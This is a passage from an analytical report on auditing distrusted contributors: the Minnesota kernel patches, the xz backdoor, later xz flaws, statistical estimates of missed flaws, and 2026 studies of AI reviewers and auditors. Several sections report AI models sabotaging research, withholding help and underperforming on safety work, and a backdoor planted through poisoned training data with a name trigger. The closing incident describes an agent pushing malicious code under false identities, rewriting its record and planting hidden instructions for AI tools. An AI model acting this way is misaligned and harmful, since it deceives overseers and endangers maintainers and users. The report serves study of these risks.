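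The board's list supports this explanation. It groups the commits by research project, and 33 of the 39 came from two projects concerned with missing checks in the code, which had produced about 164 commits between them. Two other projects, which looked for memory leaks and similar errors, had produced about 141. None of these needed a new fix, although developers had already repaired several. The method behind a patch was therefore a better guide to its quality than the university it came from.

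The list also raises a question about how thorough the review was. The maintainers of each part of the kernel could examine the 190 commits in Kroah-Hartman's first series in public, and 37 turned out to be faulty. Board members themselves checked a group of roughly 170 commits, mainly from other email addresses, and marked only one, apart from the Acosta patch, as needing a new fix. The people who sent these commits may have done better work, but the board members may also have missed errors that a specialist in the relevant part of the kernel would have noticed.

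### Revert first, or keep what passes

Kroah-Hartman proposed to revert everything first and restore whatever proved valid. "For now, it's better to be safe", he wrote. The alternative was to leave the commits in place and remove only those that failed review. The choice matters most for commits that nobody gets around to reviewing, which remain in place unless everything is reverted first.

Pavel Machek (2021) replied the next morning that a huge revert was not a good idea, and asked for examples of bad faith. Other developers objected to particular reverts. Sudip Mukherjee (2021), in *revert series of umn.edu commits for v5.11.y*, found that by the end of the first day people had already asked for 24 of the 190 not to be reverted. He had prepared the remaining 166 for the kernel's stable versions.

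These maintainers were right to object, because about 153 of the 190 reverts would have removed sound work. Together, the reverts would have changed 204 files, removing 826 lines, many of them error checks, and adding only 306. One revert would have undone a change that protected part of the kernel's storage code against malicious users, and the board later found that change correct.

However, the mass revert never took effect, so it brought none of these bugs back. A reply in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* explained that the reverts were going through normal review and would not enter the kernel version then nearing release, so developers had time to drop the unnecessary ones. In a comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Theodore Ts'o, a member of the board, confirmed that Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever reviewers found the original commit valid. On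 24 May, in *revert series of umn.edu commits*, Kroah-Hartman (2021) also turned down Mukherjee's 166 reverts because the ones that were needed had reached the main kernel.

The kernel developers had thus announced one rule but followed the other. This worked better than it might have because each proposed revert gave a maintainer a specific change to approve or reject. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman eventually submitted 37 reverts together with correct versions of the fixes, so that removing a bad patch did not restore the bug it was meant to fix.

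| | Revert first | Keep what passes |
|---|---|---|
| While the review is under way | Users lose the good fixes | Users keep any hidden flaws |
| If nobody reviews a commit | It stays out | It stays in |
| Cost in the Minnesota case | Would have removed about 153 sound changes | Left 38 faulty commits in place for up to a few more weeks |
| Where people used it after the xz disclosure | Distributors withdrawing 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Collin's review of the commits |

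Both rules require someone to read all the work eventually, and in 2021 this took a lot of work. The board thanked 85 developers for helping. On 29 April, Machek (2021) wrote in *Second set of revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* that he had held back a few reviews because he did not think they were worth the noise. He also asked why developers were doing so much extra work over three patches that were known to be bad and had never entered the kernel.

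The affair also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Kroah-Hartman asked maintainers to reject future submissions from the university by default, and implied in his cover letter that all of its commits were suspect. Kees Cook (2021) wrote for the board the next day that the vast majority seemed to have been in good faith. After the final report, Machek asked whether the kernel community owed the researchers an apology, since there had been no deception in 2021. Cook agreed that the wording should have distinguished deliberate flaws from honest mistakes. Guenter Roeck (2021) wrote that the affair had made him much less inclined to accept minor fixes from people he did not know.

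On LWN, one reader argued that a project's first duty is to its users, so it should immediately revert anything suspicious, "even by association". Another replied that nobody can blindly revert 400 patches going back to 2018. The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake could do. With four sound changes for every faulty one, reverting first makes sense only if leaving a faulty change in place is more than about four times as harmful as losing a sound one. That was unlikely for the Minnesota commits, whose faults were mostly poor handling of rare errors.

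The ratio was more lopsided for xz. Collin attributed nine of Jia Tan's roughly 500 commits to deliberate attacks, so reverting all 500 would have removed more than fifty other commits for each malicious one. But a backdoor that lets a stranger run commands on someone else's computer can easily be more than fifty times as harmful as a missing improvement to a compression tool. This favored reverting quickly, as long as a working older version was available. Distributors had one, so they could return to it within hours and leave the slow review of the commits to Collin. Kernel maintainers couldn't do this in 2021 because the suspect commits were scattered across several years of other people's work.

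### Why a name or an address is not enough

Kroah-Hartman selected commits by their umn.edu address. This missed the patches that had caused the dispute, because the researchers had sent those from Gmail accounts under false names. One developer complained about this gap in the thread and called the 190 commits "nothing more than collateral damage".

The board searched more widely, in several steps:

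1. It identified five researchers from the group's papers on the kernel.
2. It collected their other addresses, including those from jobs before and after Minnesota, and added the two false identities. This gave ten addresses in all.
3. It searched for commits that mentioned any of these addresses, for example to credit someone with reporting a bug.
4. It looked for later commits that other people had marked as fixing one of the group's.

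Kroah-Hartman's two lists contained 258 commits and the board's contained 435, so the search by email domain had missed about two in five. It had also included people who had no connection to the experiment but worked at the same university.

Even the board's search missed another account, which the university told it about. A visiting student had used the account, under the name Wenjia Zhao, to send four patches. None had entered the kernel. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021) thanked the researchers for pointing it out and welcomed their assurance that they had not tried the experiment on any other software, a question he had heard several times. The kernel's developers could learn these things only because the people under suspicion had identified themselves and were cooperating.

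Nobody could ask Jia Tan for a list of other accounts. In xz alone, Cox found Jia Tan's commits under three versions of the name and two email addresses, so even a simple search needs several terms. According to Collin's notes, the two maintainers had also committed work under each other's names by agreement. Hans Jansen, who supplied the ifunc patches, and the accounts that pressured Collin remain unidentified. If the same people contributed to other projects under different names, a search for "Jia Tan" would miss that work.

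More than one person may also work under a single name. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* analysed the style of Jia Tan's GitHub issues, using features such as sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary. A program that sorts texts into groups separated the issues best into two, which the study took as a sign that two people might have shared the account. One style was more common in early 2023 and returned when the backdoor was added, while the other dominated from mid-2023. This is weak evidence, because the method divides any collection into however many groups the user requests, and one person may write differently about different subjects. But if two people did use the account, a long record of good work by one would reveal little about the other's intentions.

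Commit records can also become misleading by accident. In June 2025, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, noticed that many commits in a submission from Cook had changed in strange ways. Cook temporarily lost access to his kernel.org account while people feared an attack. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) attributes the changes to a moment's inattention while using Git, not an attack.

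## What flaws found in xz since 2024 say about the audit

By December 2026, developers had described four more security flaws in xz, and all four were already in 5.6.2, the clean release that followed Collin's review. Nobody has attributed any of them to Jia Tan.

Debian's *Information on source package xz-utils* lists only two flaws from before the backdoor, with 2015 and 2022 numbers in CVE, the main public catalogue of security flaws. The rate of discovery has since risen from two in roughly nine years to four in two and a half. More people have been looking at xz, and an AI agent found one of the four. The code has probably not got worse, since all four flaws are older than the audit.

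| Flaw | Fixed in | Effect | In the code since | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-47611 | 5.6.3, October 2024 | A malicious file name can change what an xz command does on Windows | Unclear, but the 5.2 series needed the fix too | Orange Tsai and splitline of DEVCORE |
| CVE-2025-31115 | 5.8.1, April 2025 | A malformed compressed file can at least crash a program | 5.3.3alpha, 2022 | Harri K. Koskinen |
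| CVE-2026-34743 | 5.8.3, March 2026 | Buffer overflow, but probably in no real program | Before 5.0.0 | Cantina's AI agent, Apex |
| No CVE number at release | 5.8.4, September 2026 | Invalid memory write, which can at least crash a program | Unclear, but the 5.2 series needed the fix too | Not named |

### The four flaws

The Windows flaw affects the command-line tools but not liblzma. Older Windows programs use a limited set of characters called a code page, and Windows replaces any file name character outside that set with one that looks similar. According to the XZ Utils advisory, some of the replacements have a special meaning in a command, so an attacker could choose a file name that adds an option or points to a different directory. Version 5.6.3 avoids most of the problem by making Windows use UTF-8, which covers all the characters, but this works only on Windows 10 version 1903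 and later.

The xz tools relied on the default behaviour of Windows and lacked an instruction to change it, so no particular line was wrong. Collin reviewed the commits one at a time to see what each did, which is a poor way to notice a missing instruction.

The flaw in the multi-threaded decoder was more serious. Sam James of Gentoo announced it on 3 April 2025 and stressed that it was unrelated to the events of the previous year and "wasn't introduced by Jia". He did not name the person who wrote the faulty code. The dates support his statement, since Debian had packaged 5.3.3alpha by October 2022 and Jia Tan is not known to have merged changes directly before that December. Collin's notes also begin in December 2022, so his review did not cover the commits that created the decoder.

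Given invalid input, the decoder could free a block of memory while still using it, or write to an address it had calculated from an empty pointer. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2025-31115* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10, assuming that an attacker could crash a program but not read or change its data. In March 2024, Joey Hess had warned about this general kind of flaw, in which a prepared file causes a memory error in any program that opens it. If Jia Tan had written the code, many people would probably have taken the flaw for the second backdoor.

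OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because it had no test program for the multi-threaded decoder. A program that used the same shared function as the other xz test programs would also have missed it, because that function called the library in a way that could never have triggered the fault. XZ Utils has since added the missing program and changed the shared function, and the improved test detects the bug.

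The flaw Apex found was much older. An .xz file ends with an index, which records the sizes of the data blocks before it. If a program read an index with no entries, liblzma zeroed the internal number that determines how much memory to reserve. If the program then added an entry, the library reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. Collin (2026), in *liblzma*, dated the bug to before version 5.0.0, which came out in 2010, more than ten years before Jia Tan's first patch.

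Few programs use these functions, and according to XZ Utils there is normally no reason to add entries to an index that a program has just read. James (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix*, likewise did not believe any application was vulnerable. heise online's *XZ Utils 5.8.3* reported disagreement about the severity. SUSE's *CVE-2026-34743* lists scores of 5.3 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 7.4 from SUSE. The first score is based on an easy network attack that does little damage, and SUSE's on a difficult local attack that could do a lot.

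The September 2026 flaw occurs when a decoder fails to get the memory it requested and the program then reuses that decoder for a different file. *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix* (James, 2026), which forwards Collin's release notes, describes about a dozen other repairs. One fixes a bug in the search tool xzgrep, where a quotation mark at the end of an option could cause an unrelated command to run. Another gives xzdiff a safety measure that the developers had added to xzgrep in August 2022 but forgotten to copy across.

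Collin backported ten of the fixes in 5.8.4 to all three older branches, including 5.2. Most of these flaws are therefore probably old. However, Jia Tan also worked on the 5.2 branch and released one version from it, so a flaw's presence in that branch is not enough to tell who wrote it.

Two of the other bugs first appeared in version 5.7.1alpha, which the project released in January 2025. One is another case of xz using memory after freeing it, which happens when xz prints progress details somewhere other than a terminal. Jia Tan had been gone for ten months by then, and few free-software projects were under closer watch. Honest developers still made the kind of mistake that a suspicious reader would have marked as possible sabotage in Jia Tan's code.

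Version 5.8.5 may add to the list. Debian's package tracker shows that it entered unstable on 3 December 2026. The next day the tracker listed three open security issues in each of the versions in testing, stable and the previous stable release, but none in unstable, which suggests that 5.8.5 fixes them. Debian had not described the issues by 5 December. The previous stable release uses 5.4.1, from January 2023. Debian may not have checked each version yet, but if 5.4.1 has the flaws, they date from when Jia Tan had barely begun to merge changes.

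### Why a bug is weak evidence of intent

Other compression software with no known saboteur has had at least as many flaws. Version 1.4 of zlib, a library at least as widespread as liblzma, fixed 14 vulnerabilities in November 2026, one of them critical, according to OpenNET's *В библиотеке zlib 1.4 устранено 14 уязвимостей* (2026). Coopersmith passed on a set of reports from GitHub's security researchers about the archive program 7-Zip in *Various memory access violations in 7-Zip* (2026). TechSpot's *7-Zip patches a flaw that could run malware* (July 2026) reported a buffer overflow in 7-Zip's code for unpacking XZ data. That flaw closely matches what Hess feared, but in a different program.

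A fault reveals little about its author's motives, as a rough calculation shows. Collin attributed nine of Jia Tan's roughly 500 commits to deliberate attacks. About one in seven of the University of Minnesota commits were faulty, apparently through honest mistakes. Suppose that honest commits in xz are faulty equally often and that every malicious commit contains a visible fault. Among 500 commits, a reviewer would then find 9 malicious ones and about 70 honest mistakes, so about 11% of the faulty commits would be malicious.

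The Minnesota researchers relied on automated tools and probably made more mistakes than most developers do. If only one honest commit in fifty were faulty, there would be about 10 honest mistakes alongside the 9 malicious commits, and nearly half of the faults would be deliberate. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often honest people make a particular kind of mistake before treating it as evidence of malice.

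The later flaws do not provide a failure rate for Collin's audit either, because he was looking for sabotage in about sixteen months of commits, and most of the faulty code is older than those commits or of uncertain date. They show how long a serious bug can last in code that many people use and some have studied. The index flaw survived the audit, two tools that search source code for errors, and the attention that followed the backdoor, and nobody reported it for nearly two more years.

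### Estimating what a review leaves behind

A review can also miss planted flaws, and the number it leaves behind depends on its detection rate, d, the probability that it finds a given planted flaw. If an attacker planted N flaws, the review will find about Nd of them on average. Someone who knows only the number found, k, can turn this around and estimate that there were k/d flaws to begin with. The number remaining is then roughly

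k/d − k = k(1 − d)/d

For xz, k is 1, because the Landlock sabotage is the only sabotage that people found by reading the code. Freund discovered the backdoor by timing logins, and Collin already knew what the attack looked like and which files it used when he identified its eight commits. Counting those eight would make the reading look much more effective than it was. Commenters on GitHub found the Landlock sabotage before Collin's systematic review, which found no further sabotage.

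If readers detect 80% of planted flaws, one find suggests that about 0.25 remain on average. If they detect 40%, it suggests 1.5. A single find is very little to base either estimate on. At a 40% detection rate, the chance of finding exactly one flaw is 40% if the attacker planted one, 48% if two, 43% if three and 35% if four, so the result hardly distinguishes between these cases. At an 80% detection rate, the result is more informative, since the chance drops from 80% with one flaw to 32% with two and 10% with three.

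The formula breaks down when a review finds nothing, because it then gives zero for any detection rate above zero, even a very poor one. Here it helps to start from a prior probability, p, that the work contains one planted flaw. A review can come up empty in two ways:

- There is a flaw and the review misses it, with probability p(1 − d).
- There is no flaw, with probability 1 − p.

These add up to 1 − pd. The chance that a flaw is still there is the first as a share of the total:

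p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.4, this is 0.06/0.96, or about 6%. An entire review has lowered the risk only from 10% to 6%. The prior also matters a great deal:

| Chance of a flaw before the review | After an empty review with d = 0.4 | After an empty review with d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 38% | 17% |

A prior of 10% might suit a contributor people vaguely doubt. It seems too low for the several hundred remaining commits of someone who had already planted a backdoor and disabled a sandbox, though nobody knows the right figure.

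A second review helps if the two reviewers tend to miss different things. Two independent readings that each catch a flaw 40% of the time (d = 0.4) will both miss it 36% of the time. Together they are equivalent to one reading with d = 0.64 and would reduce a 10% risk to just under 4%. Collin had already read and approved much of the code, so his two readings were far from independent.

Both formulas also assume that d is the same for every flaw, but an attacker can choose flaws that reviewers are likely to miss. Suppose Jia Tan had planted one flaw that reviewers find 80% of the time and another that they find 10% of the time. If they found the first, applying the 80% rate to every flaw would give an estimate of 0.25 flaws remaining. The true expected number would be 0.9, the probability that they had missed the harder flaw. Reviewers mostly find the easy flaws, so using their success rate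 on those underestimates how many flaws remain.

Jia Tan was the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz and could see which parts of the library it tested, and therefore where a planted bug was more likely to go unnoticed. OSS-Fuzz never tested the multi-threaded decoder, where an accidental bug went unreported for more than two years. A deliberate bug there could have lasted as long, though there is no evidence that Jia Tan used this gap.

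### Whether better checks would have caught the backdoor

Two retrospective studies examined whether someone could have detected the attack before Freund did. One looked at how Debian imports software and the other at how Jia Tan behaved.

For *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Kekäläinen worked through the checks available to a careful Debian packager. He downloaded the Debian source packages of xz from 5.2.4 onward, along with the original tarballs, and took these steps:

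1. He verified the signatures of the upstream maintainer and the Debian packager.
2. He compared the checksum of the tarball in Debian with that of the one on the project's website.
3. He compared the contents of successive releases.
4. He compared the package with Debian's Git repository, and the tarball with the upstream one.

The first two steps would not have helped with 5.6.0, because they test whether someone replaced the tarball after the maintainer signed it, and Jia Tan was that maintainer. The comparisons could have revealed the altered build file, but Kekäläinen thinks they could not have shown that it was malicious.

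The comparisons also turn up harmless differences. In one recent xz package, the changelog's timestamp differed by a few minutes from the one in Git, apparently because the packager had rerun a command after uploading. Kekäläinen thinks Debian's packagers work in so many different ways that it is hard to tell an unusual habit from an attack. He also notes that 7% of Debian's source packages are not in Git on its main server.

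Hindsight usually makes a missed warning look more obvious than it was. Kekäläinen already knew which file was malicious and what it did, so his negative answer is more convincing than a positive one would have been. It is still one expert's judgement, and nobody tested it by giving the tarball to packagers who had not heard of the attack and counting how many noticed.

Kekäläinen also suggests giving a large language model the differences between two releases and asking it to find suspicious changes. He reports no result for 5.6.0. A test on that release would now be hard to interpret, because a model trained since March 2024 almost certainly had descriptions of this backdoor in its training data and might recognize it.

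*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* takes the other approach. For this paper, researchers at the University of Iceland collected the project's commits, GitHub issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025 and looked for changes in Jia Tan's behaviour. They measured the size and time of commits, the emotional tone of messages, and "centrality", which here means how much of the code a person has worked on compared with everyone else.

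Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time they edited a file, compared with 47 for Collin. The largest changes came when Jia Tan inserted the backdoor, and Jia Tan's centrality also peaked around then. The study proposes a monitoring system that would flag files for closer testing when a contributor's influence on the code and their relationships with other developers both changed by more than a set amount.

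Each of these signals has an innocent explanation. Jia Tan did much of the project's translation and documentation work, which can change hundreds of lines in one file. The sizes of the changes also varied so widely (standard deviation 492 lines) that a few very large ones could account for much of the difference. Any new maintainer becomes more central as they take over more work. The researchers acknowledge that Jia Tan also made harmless commits at unusual hours, for example in January 2023.

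Hindsight is a bigger problem here than in Kekäläinen's study. The researchers knew who the attacker was and when the attack happened, and they looked for measurements that stood out at those times. With enough measurements, something will stand out for almost anyone. They compared Jia Tan's commit sizes with those of only one other person, Collin, and did not set thresholds for triggering an alarm. We therefore cannot tell whether their system would have singled out Jia Tan in early 2024, or how many honest developers it would also have flagged.

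Nealon searched 20 projects for newcomers who merged their own work, and the search flagged three honest people. If that rate held, a search of 10,000 projects would flag about 1,500 honest people for somebody to investigate.

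## How often reviewers find flaws planted on purpose

Experiments can measure how often reviewers find flaws, which the xz audit could not, because the organisers plant the flaws and know where they all are. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and the results depended heavily on whether the reviewers were examining ordinary code, research or training data.

### Ordinary code

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored AI reviewers on planted bugs that anyone can confirm by running the program on a malicious file that crashes it. AI agents hid memory errors in ordinary maintenance work on 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, including xz. Each agent also had to supply an input that triggered its bug. This produced 1,088 working bugs.

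Three AI reviewers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, then examined every change without seeing the trigger and repaired whatever they thought was wrong. The researchers ran the trigger again on the repaired code. A reviewer got credit only if the code still built and no longer crashed, and got no credit for discarding the whole change. Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the bugs, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The table gives the share of bugs that still worked after review.

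| Where the agent hid the bug | Bugs | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit for an assigned task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| One commit resembling the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| A history of 50 to 199 real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

In the last row, the agents nearly always spread the bug over at least two commits. In one case, an early commit changed how one of the program's tables grew, and a later one changed the limit the program checked before reading from it. Each commit looked safe alone, but together they let the program read past the end of the table. All three reviewers missed this bug even though they had the whole history. Someone reading one commit at a time, as Collin mostly did, would probably find such a combination even harder to spot.

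Sonnet 5 caught 90% of the same 143 bugs when it received only the altered commits and those that depended on them, but 80% when it received the full history.

One of the bugs that Sonnet 5 missed was in xz, where an AI agent had removed a line that reset part of the program's state. Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of the project's tests and about 800,000 rounds of automated testing with random input, found no errors, and approved the change without ever opening the altered commits. The other two reviewers caught the bug. Across the whole experiment, running a project's own tests was not associated with better results, but writing new test inputs was. Sonnet 5 wrote no new inputs in 60% of the reviews where it missed the bug, compared with 27% of those where it caught it. This may partly be because reviewers test code more when they already suspect it.

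GPT-6-Sol caught 91% of the bugs overall, but only 69% of those that Sonnet 5 missed. All three reviewers missed 28 of the 1,088 bugs, because some bugs were hard for every reviewer. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed only one or two. Adding reviewers therefore helps, but less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

Yang and colleagues did not test human reviewers or measure how often the AI reviewers rejected harmless changes. They used only memory errors and told the reviewers to look for them. Neither known act of sabotage in xz was a memory error. The full stop that disabled the sandbox did not crash anything, and the backdoor depended on a file that was not in the repository.

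### Research code and results

A researcher can sabotage a study without introducing an error that anyone can trigger, for example by choosing a dataset in which the effect is weak, measuring success badly or training a model with an unsuitable setting. The code still runs and produces real numbers, but the conclusion drawn from them is wrong.

Earlier tests, such as Auditing Sabotage Bench, planted flaws in the code of published machine-learning papers, so an AI auditor might already have known the correct result. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, avoided this by starting with ten new questions about AI safety. The experiment had these steps:

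1. One expert researcher answered each question as well as possible, which produced ten honest projects.
2. The same researcher repeated nine of the projects with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion, in three cases twice. This gave 12 sabotaged projects with 33 planted flaws, 17 of which were major.
3. A group of 25 people carried out 104 audits, each of one project. They had 90 minutes of working time, the final report, the code, and a record of file changes and commands. They could use AI assistants and run new experiments without a spending limit.
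4. Each auditor estimated the probability of sabotage and made up to five guesses about how the researcher had done it.

The auditors knew that about half the projects were sabotaged. They put the chance of sabotage at 50% or more in 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects (a hit rate of 55%) and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (a false-alarm rate of 35%). Lowering the threshold to 30% raised the hit rate to 82%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 73%. When one audit of each kind was picked at random, the sabotaged project had the higher rating 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty range for that figure is 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance.

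The auditors also had trouble identifying specific flaws. They got full credit for a diagnosis precise enough for someone to repair the flaw, and half credit for a partial one.

| Auditor | Full diagnoses | Score with half credit | Score after pooling audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 17.4% | 21.9% | 47.0% (three to six audits) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.8% | 32.6% | 42.4% (two audits) |
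| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 31.8% | 40.9% (two audits) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 45.5% (two audits) |

The AI auditors in the table worked alone and could not run experiments. They probably did better than individual people, though with only ten research questions the difference could be due to chance. On the random-pair measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 74% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73%. The people had one disadvantage, which was that they could use only AI models released by June 2026, before either of these came out.

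Pooling assumes that someone can pick the correct diagnoses out of the wrong ones. Even then, 16 of the 33 flaws escaped every human auditor who looked. If the auditors' misses had been independent, about eight would have done so. When Shenoy and colleagues combined every human and AI report, 13 flaws still lacked a full diagnosis, including five major ones.

One project tested whether an AI model could predict how training would change another model's behaviour. In the honest version, a specially trained predictor worked better than an untrained one, and in the sabotaged version the result was the opposite. All five auditors noticed within 30 minutes that one training setting was much too low. The saboteur had revealed this by running a late comparison in which a higher setting unexpectedly did better. None of them identified the other two major flaws, a narrow choice of test cases and a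 poor measure of success. An auditor who finds one serious flaw may therefore stop looking too early.

Another project tested whether someone could plant a hidden political bias in a model through its training examples. The honest experiment tried two sources of examples and succeeded with one. The first sabotaged version used only the source that had failed, which led to the conclusion that a filter had defeated the attack. One of four auditors noticed that the successful source was missing. In a second sabotaged version, one of three auditors identified the flaw but still thought the work was probably not sabotaged. This was reasonable because honest researchers also choose poor methods.

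An unexpected result is weak evidence of a planted flaw. Before six of the honest experiments, researchers predicted the answers to the main questions, and only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct.

The saboteur rated how easy each attack would be to detect, and these ratings were moderately accurate. No person or AI system found any flaw in the attacks rated hardest to detect. This group had only two distinct attacks, but they suggest that someone who can choose when to cheat would be caught less often than these averages imply.

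Human review can still catch what an AI audit misses. In January 2026 Anthropic described a test in which auditors examined AI models rather than past work. Three of the models had been made into saboteurs, and Anthropic's automated auditor exposed only one of them. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading the transcripts the automated auditor had scored as most worrying.

### Training data

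Training data is harder to judge by reading, because the harm appears only in a model trained on it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses to screen such data. They instructed a Claude model to write examples that would pass the monitor but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue harmful or unintended aims. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

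This test shows that an attacker benefits from knowing what a check can detect. Jia Tan had a similar advantage as the xz contact for OSS-Fuzz. The test does not give a detection rate for ordinary use, because it was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of several defences.

A screen can also fail because it examines the wrong set of examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data could have almost no effect until they mixed it with clean data. In their main experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model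 answered in German 72% of the time when a request mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

The extra training was not the cause, since training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. Removing the names also eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model cannot at first tell whether the German goes with the task or with the name, because the two always occur together, and it mostly links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when a request contains the trigger. With some of the letters changed, it is

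L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and b describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and b = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

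The same thing happened with a harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The researchers used examples of a model cheating on how its work was scored, each paired with an instruction to cheat. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate stayed near the original level under a normal instruction.

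These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and did not cover the initial training of a large model. In one of the models, a large enough quantity of poison also worked without clean data. But the main result is a serious problem for an audit that collects everything a distrusted contributor wrote and examines it separately, because reading the examples or training a test model on them might reveal nothing. Similarly, the xz test files did nothing until the altered build file unpacked them.

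A better test would be to train one model on the full mixture and another on that mixture without the suspect examples, then compare them. Even this could fail if the auditor did not know the trigger, because the German-speaking model behaved normally for everyone except Michael.

### How common such sabotage is

What a flag means depends on how often sabotage occurs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for sabotage in three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 by having each model do simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The tasks included writing training data and summarising experiments, often for research meant to make AI models less inclined to protect themselves or report people to the authorities. Some of the work would change the model doing it. An AI grader flagged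 a small share of the runs as sabotage, but every flagged run that people checked was a false alarm.

Souly and colleagues therefore reported no confirmed sabotage. Two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research they objected to, but did so openly. The study has several limits. A model might sabotage work only when it is confident it won't be caught, or under some untested condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than a quarter of cases, so its behaviour may not represent real use. The result also depends on the grader, which the researchers found hard to tune without confirmed examples of sabotage. The auditors of research projects missed a lot, so the grader could easily have missed some sabotage too. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

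Other tests have found misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) put Gemini models in 17 simulated situations that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of these cases happened because the model was too eager to reach a goal or play a role. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and mislabelling data in simulations, but its case studies do not give a rate. The evidence closest to real work comes from OpenAI, which, according to Shenoy and colleagues, found models withholding help in the company's own safety research without disclosing it. GPT-6 Astra also completed fewer coding tasks when they were presented as safety research.

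These figures are not base rates for real projects, because the simulations deliberately created temptations. They suggest that most work by current models is not sabotage, which makes false alarms a serious problem. If 1% of projects were sabotaged and people audited them as they did in the experiment, only 1.6% of the projects they flagged would be sabotaged.

### Using these rates in a real audit

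An audit of someone already caught cheating starts with a probability of sabotage much higher than 1%, but the auditors' opinions would not change that probability much. If a project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, a flag from one of the human auditors would raise this to 61%, and the lack of a flag would lower it to 41%.

The difference between code and research also affects the estimate of how many flaws remain after a review. If a review finds one planted flaw, a detection rate of 88% implies that about 0.14 remain on average. At 17%, the rate for full diagnoses by people auditing research, nearly five remain. Even if that estimate is rough, it would be a good reason to repeat an important experiment from the beginning instead of rereading its record.

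Real auditors could do better than those in the experiment, because they could spend weeks on a project instead of 90 minutes and have more experience of the field. The saboteur also had an unusual advantage, having already completed the honest version and learned which conclusion to avoid. On the other hand, the auditors knew how common sabotage was. They were also told the truth after each audit, as real auditors would not be, and this may have helped them with the next. A real saboteur could also do honest work whenever cheating looked too risky, whereas the one in the experiment had to attack every project they were given. All 12 sabotaged projects came from this one person, so another saboteur might be much easier or harder to catch.

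The rates for ordinary code are more useful for judging Joey Hess's worry about a second, hidden flaw in xz, because Yang and colleagues planted the type of memory error he had in mind. Their reviewers missed between 17% and 24% of the errors spread through a long commit history. If the same AI reviewers found nothing in Jia Tan's commits, Hess would have much less reason to worry, provided Jia Tan was no better at hiding such bugs than the AI agents were.

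## AI agents under suspicion and the searches of past records in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to reconstruct several days of an AI agent's activity after the agent attacked a real open-source project during a test. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had given it a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data.

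According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent looked for a way to solve the exercise through a public GitHub project whose maintainers had no connection to the exercise. It researched the maintainers, submitted a pull request with malicious code, and created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding tool that might read them. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment.

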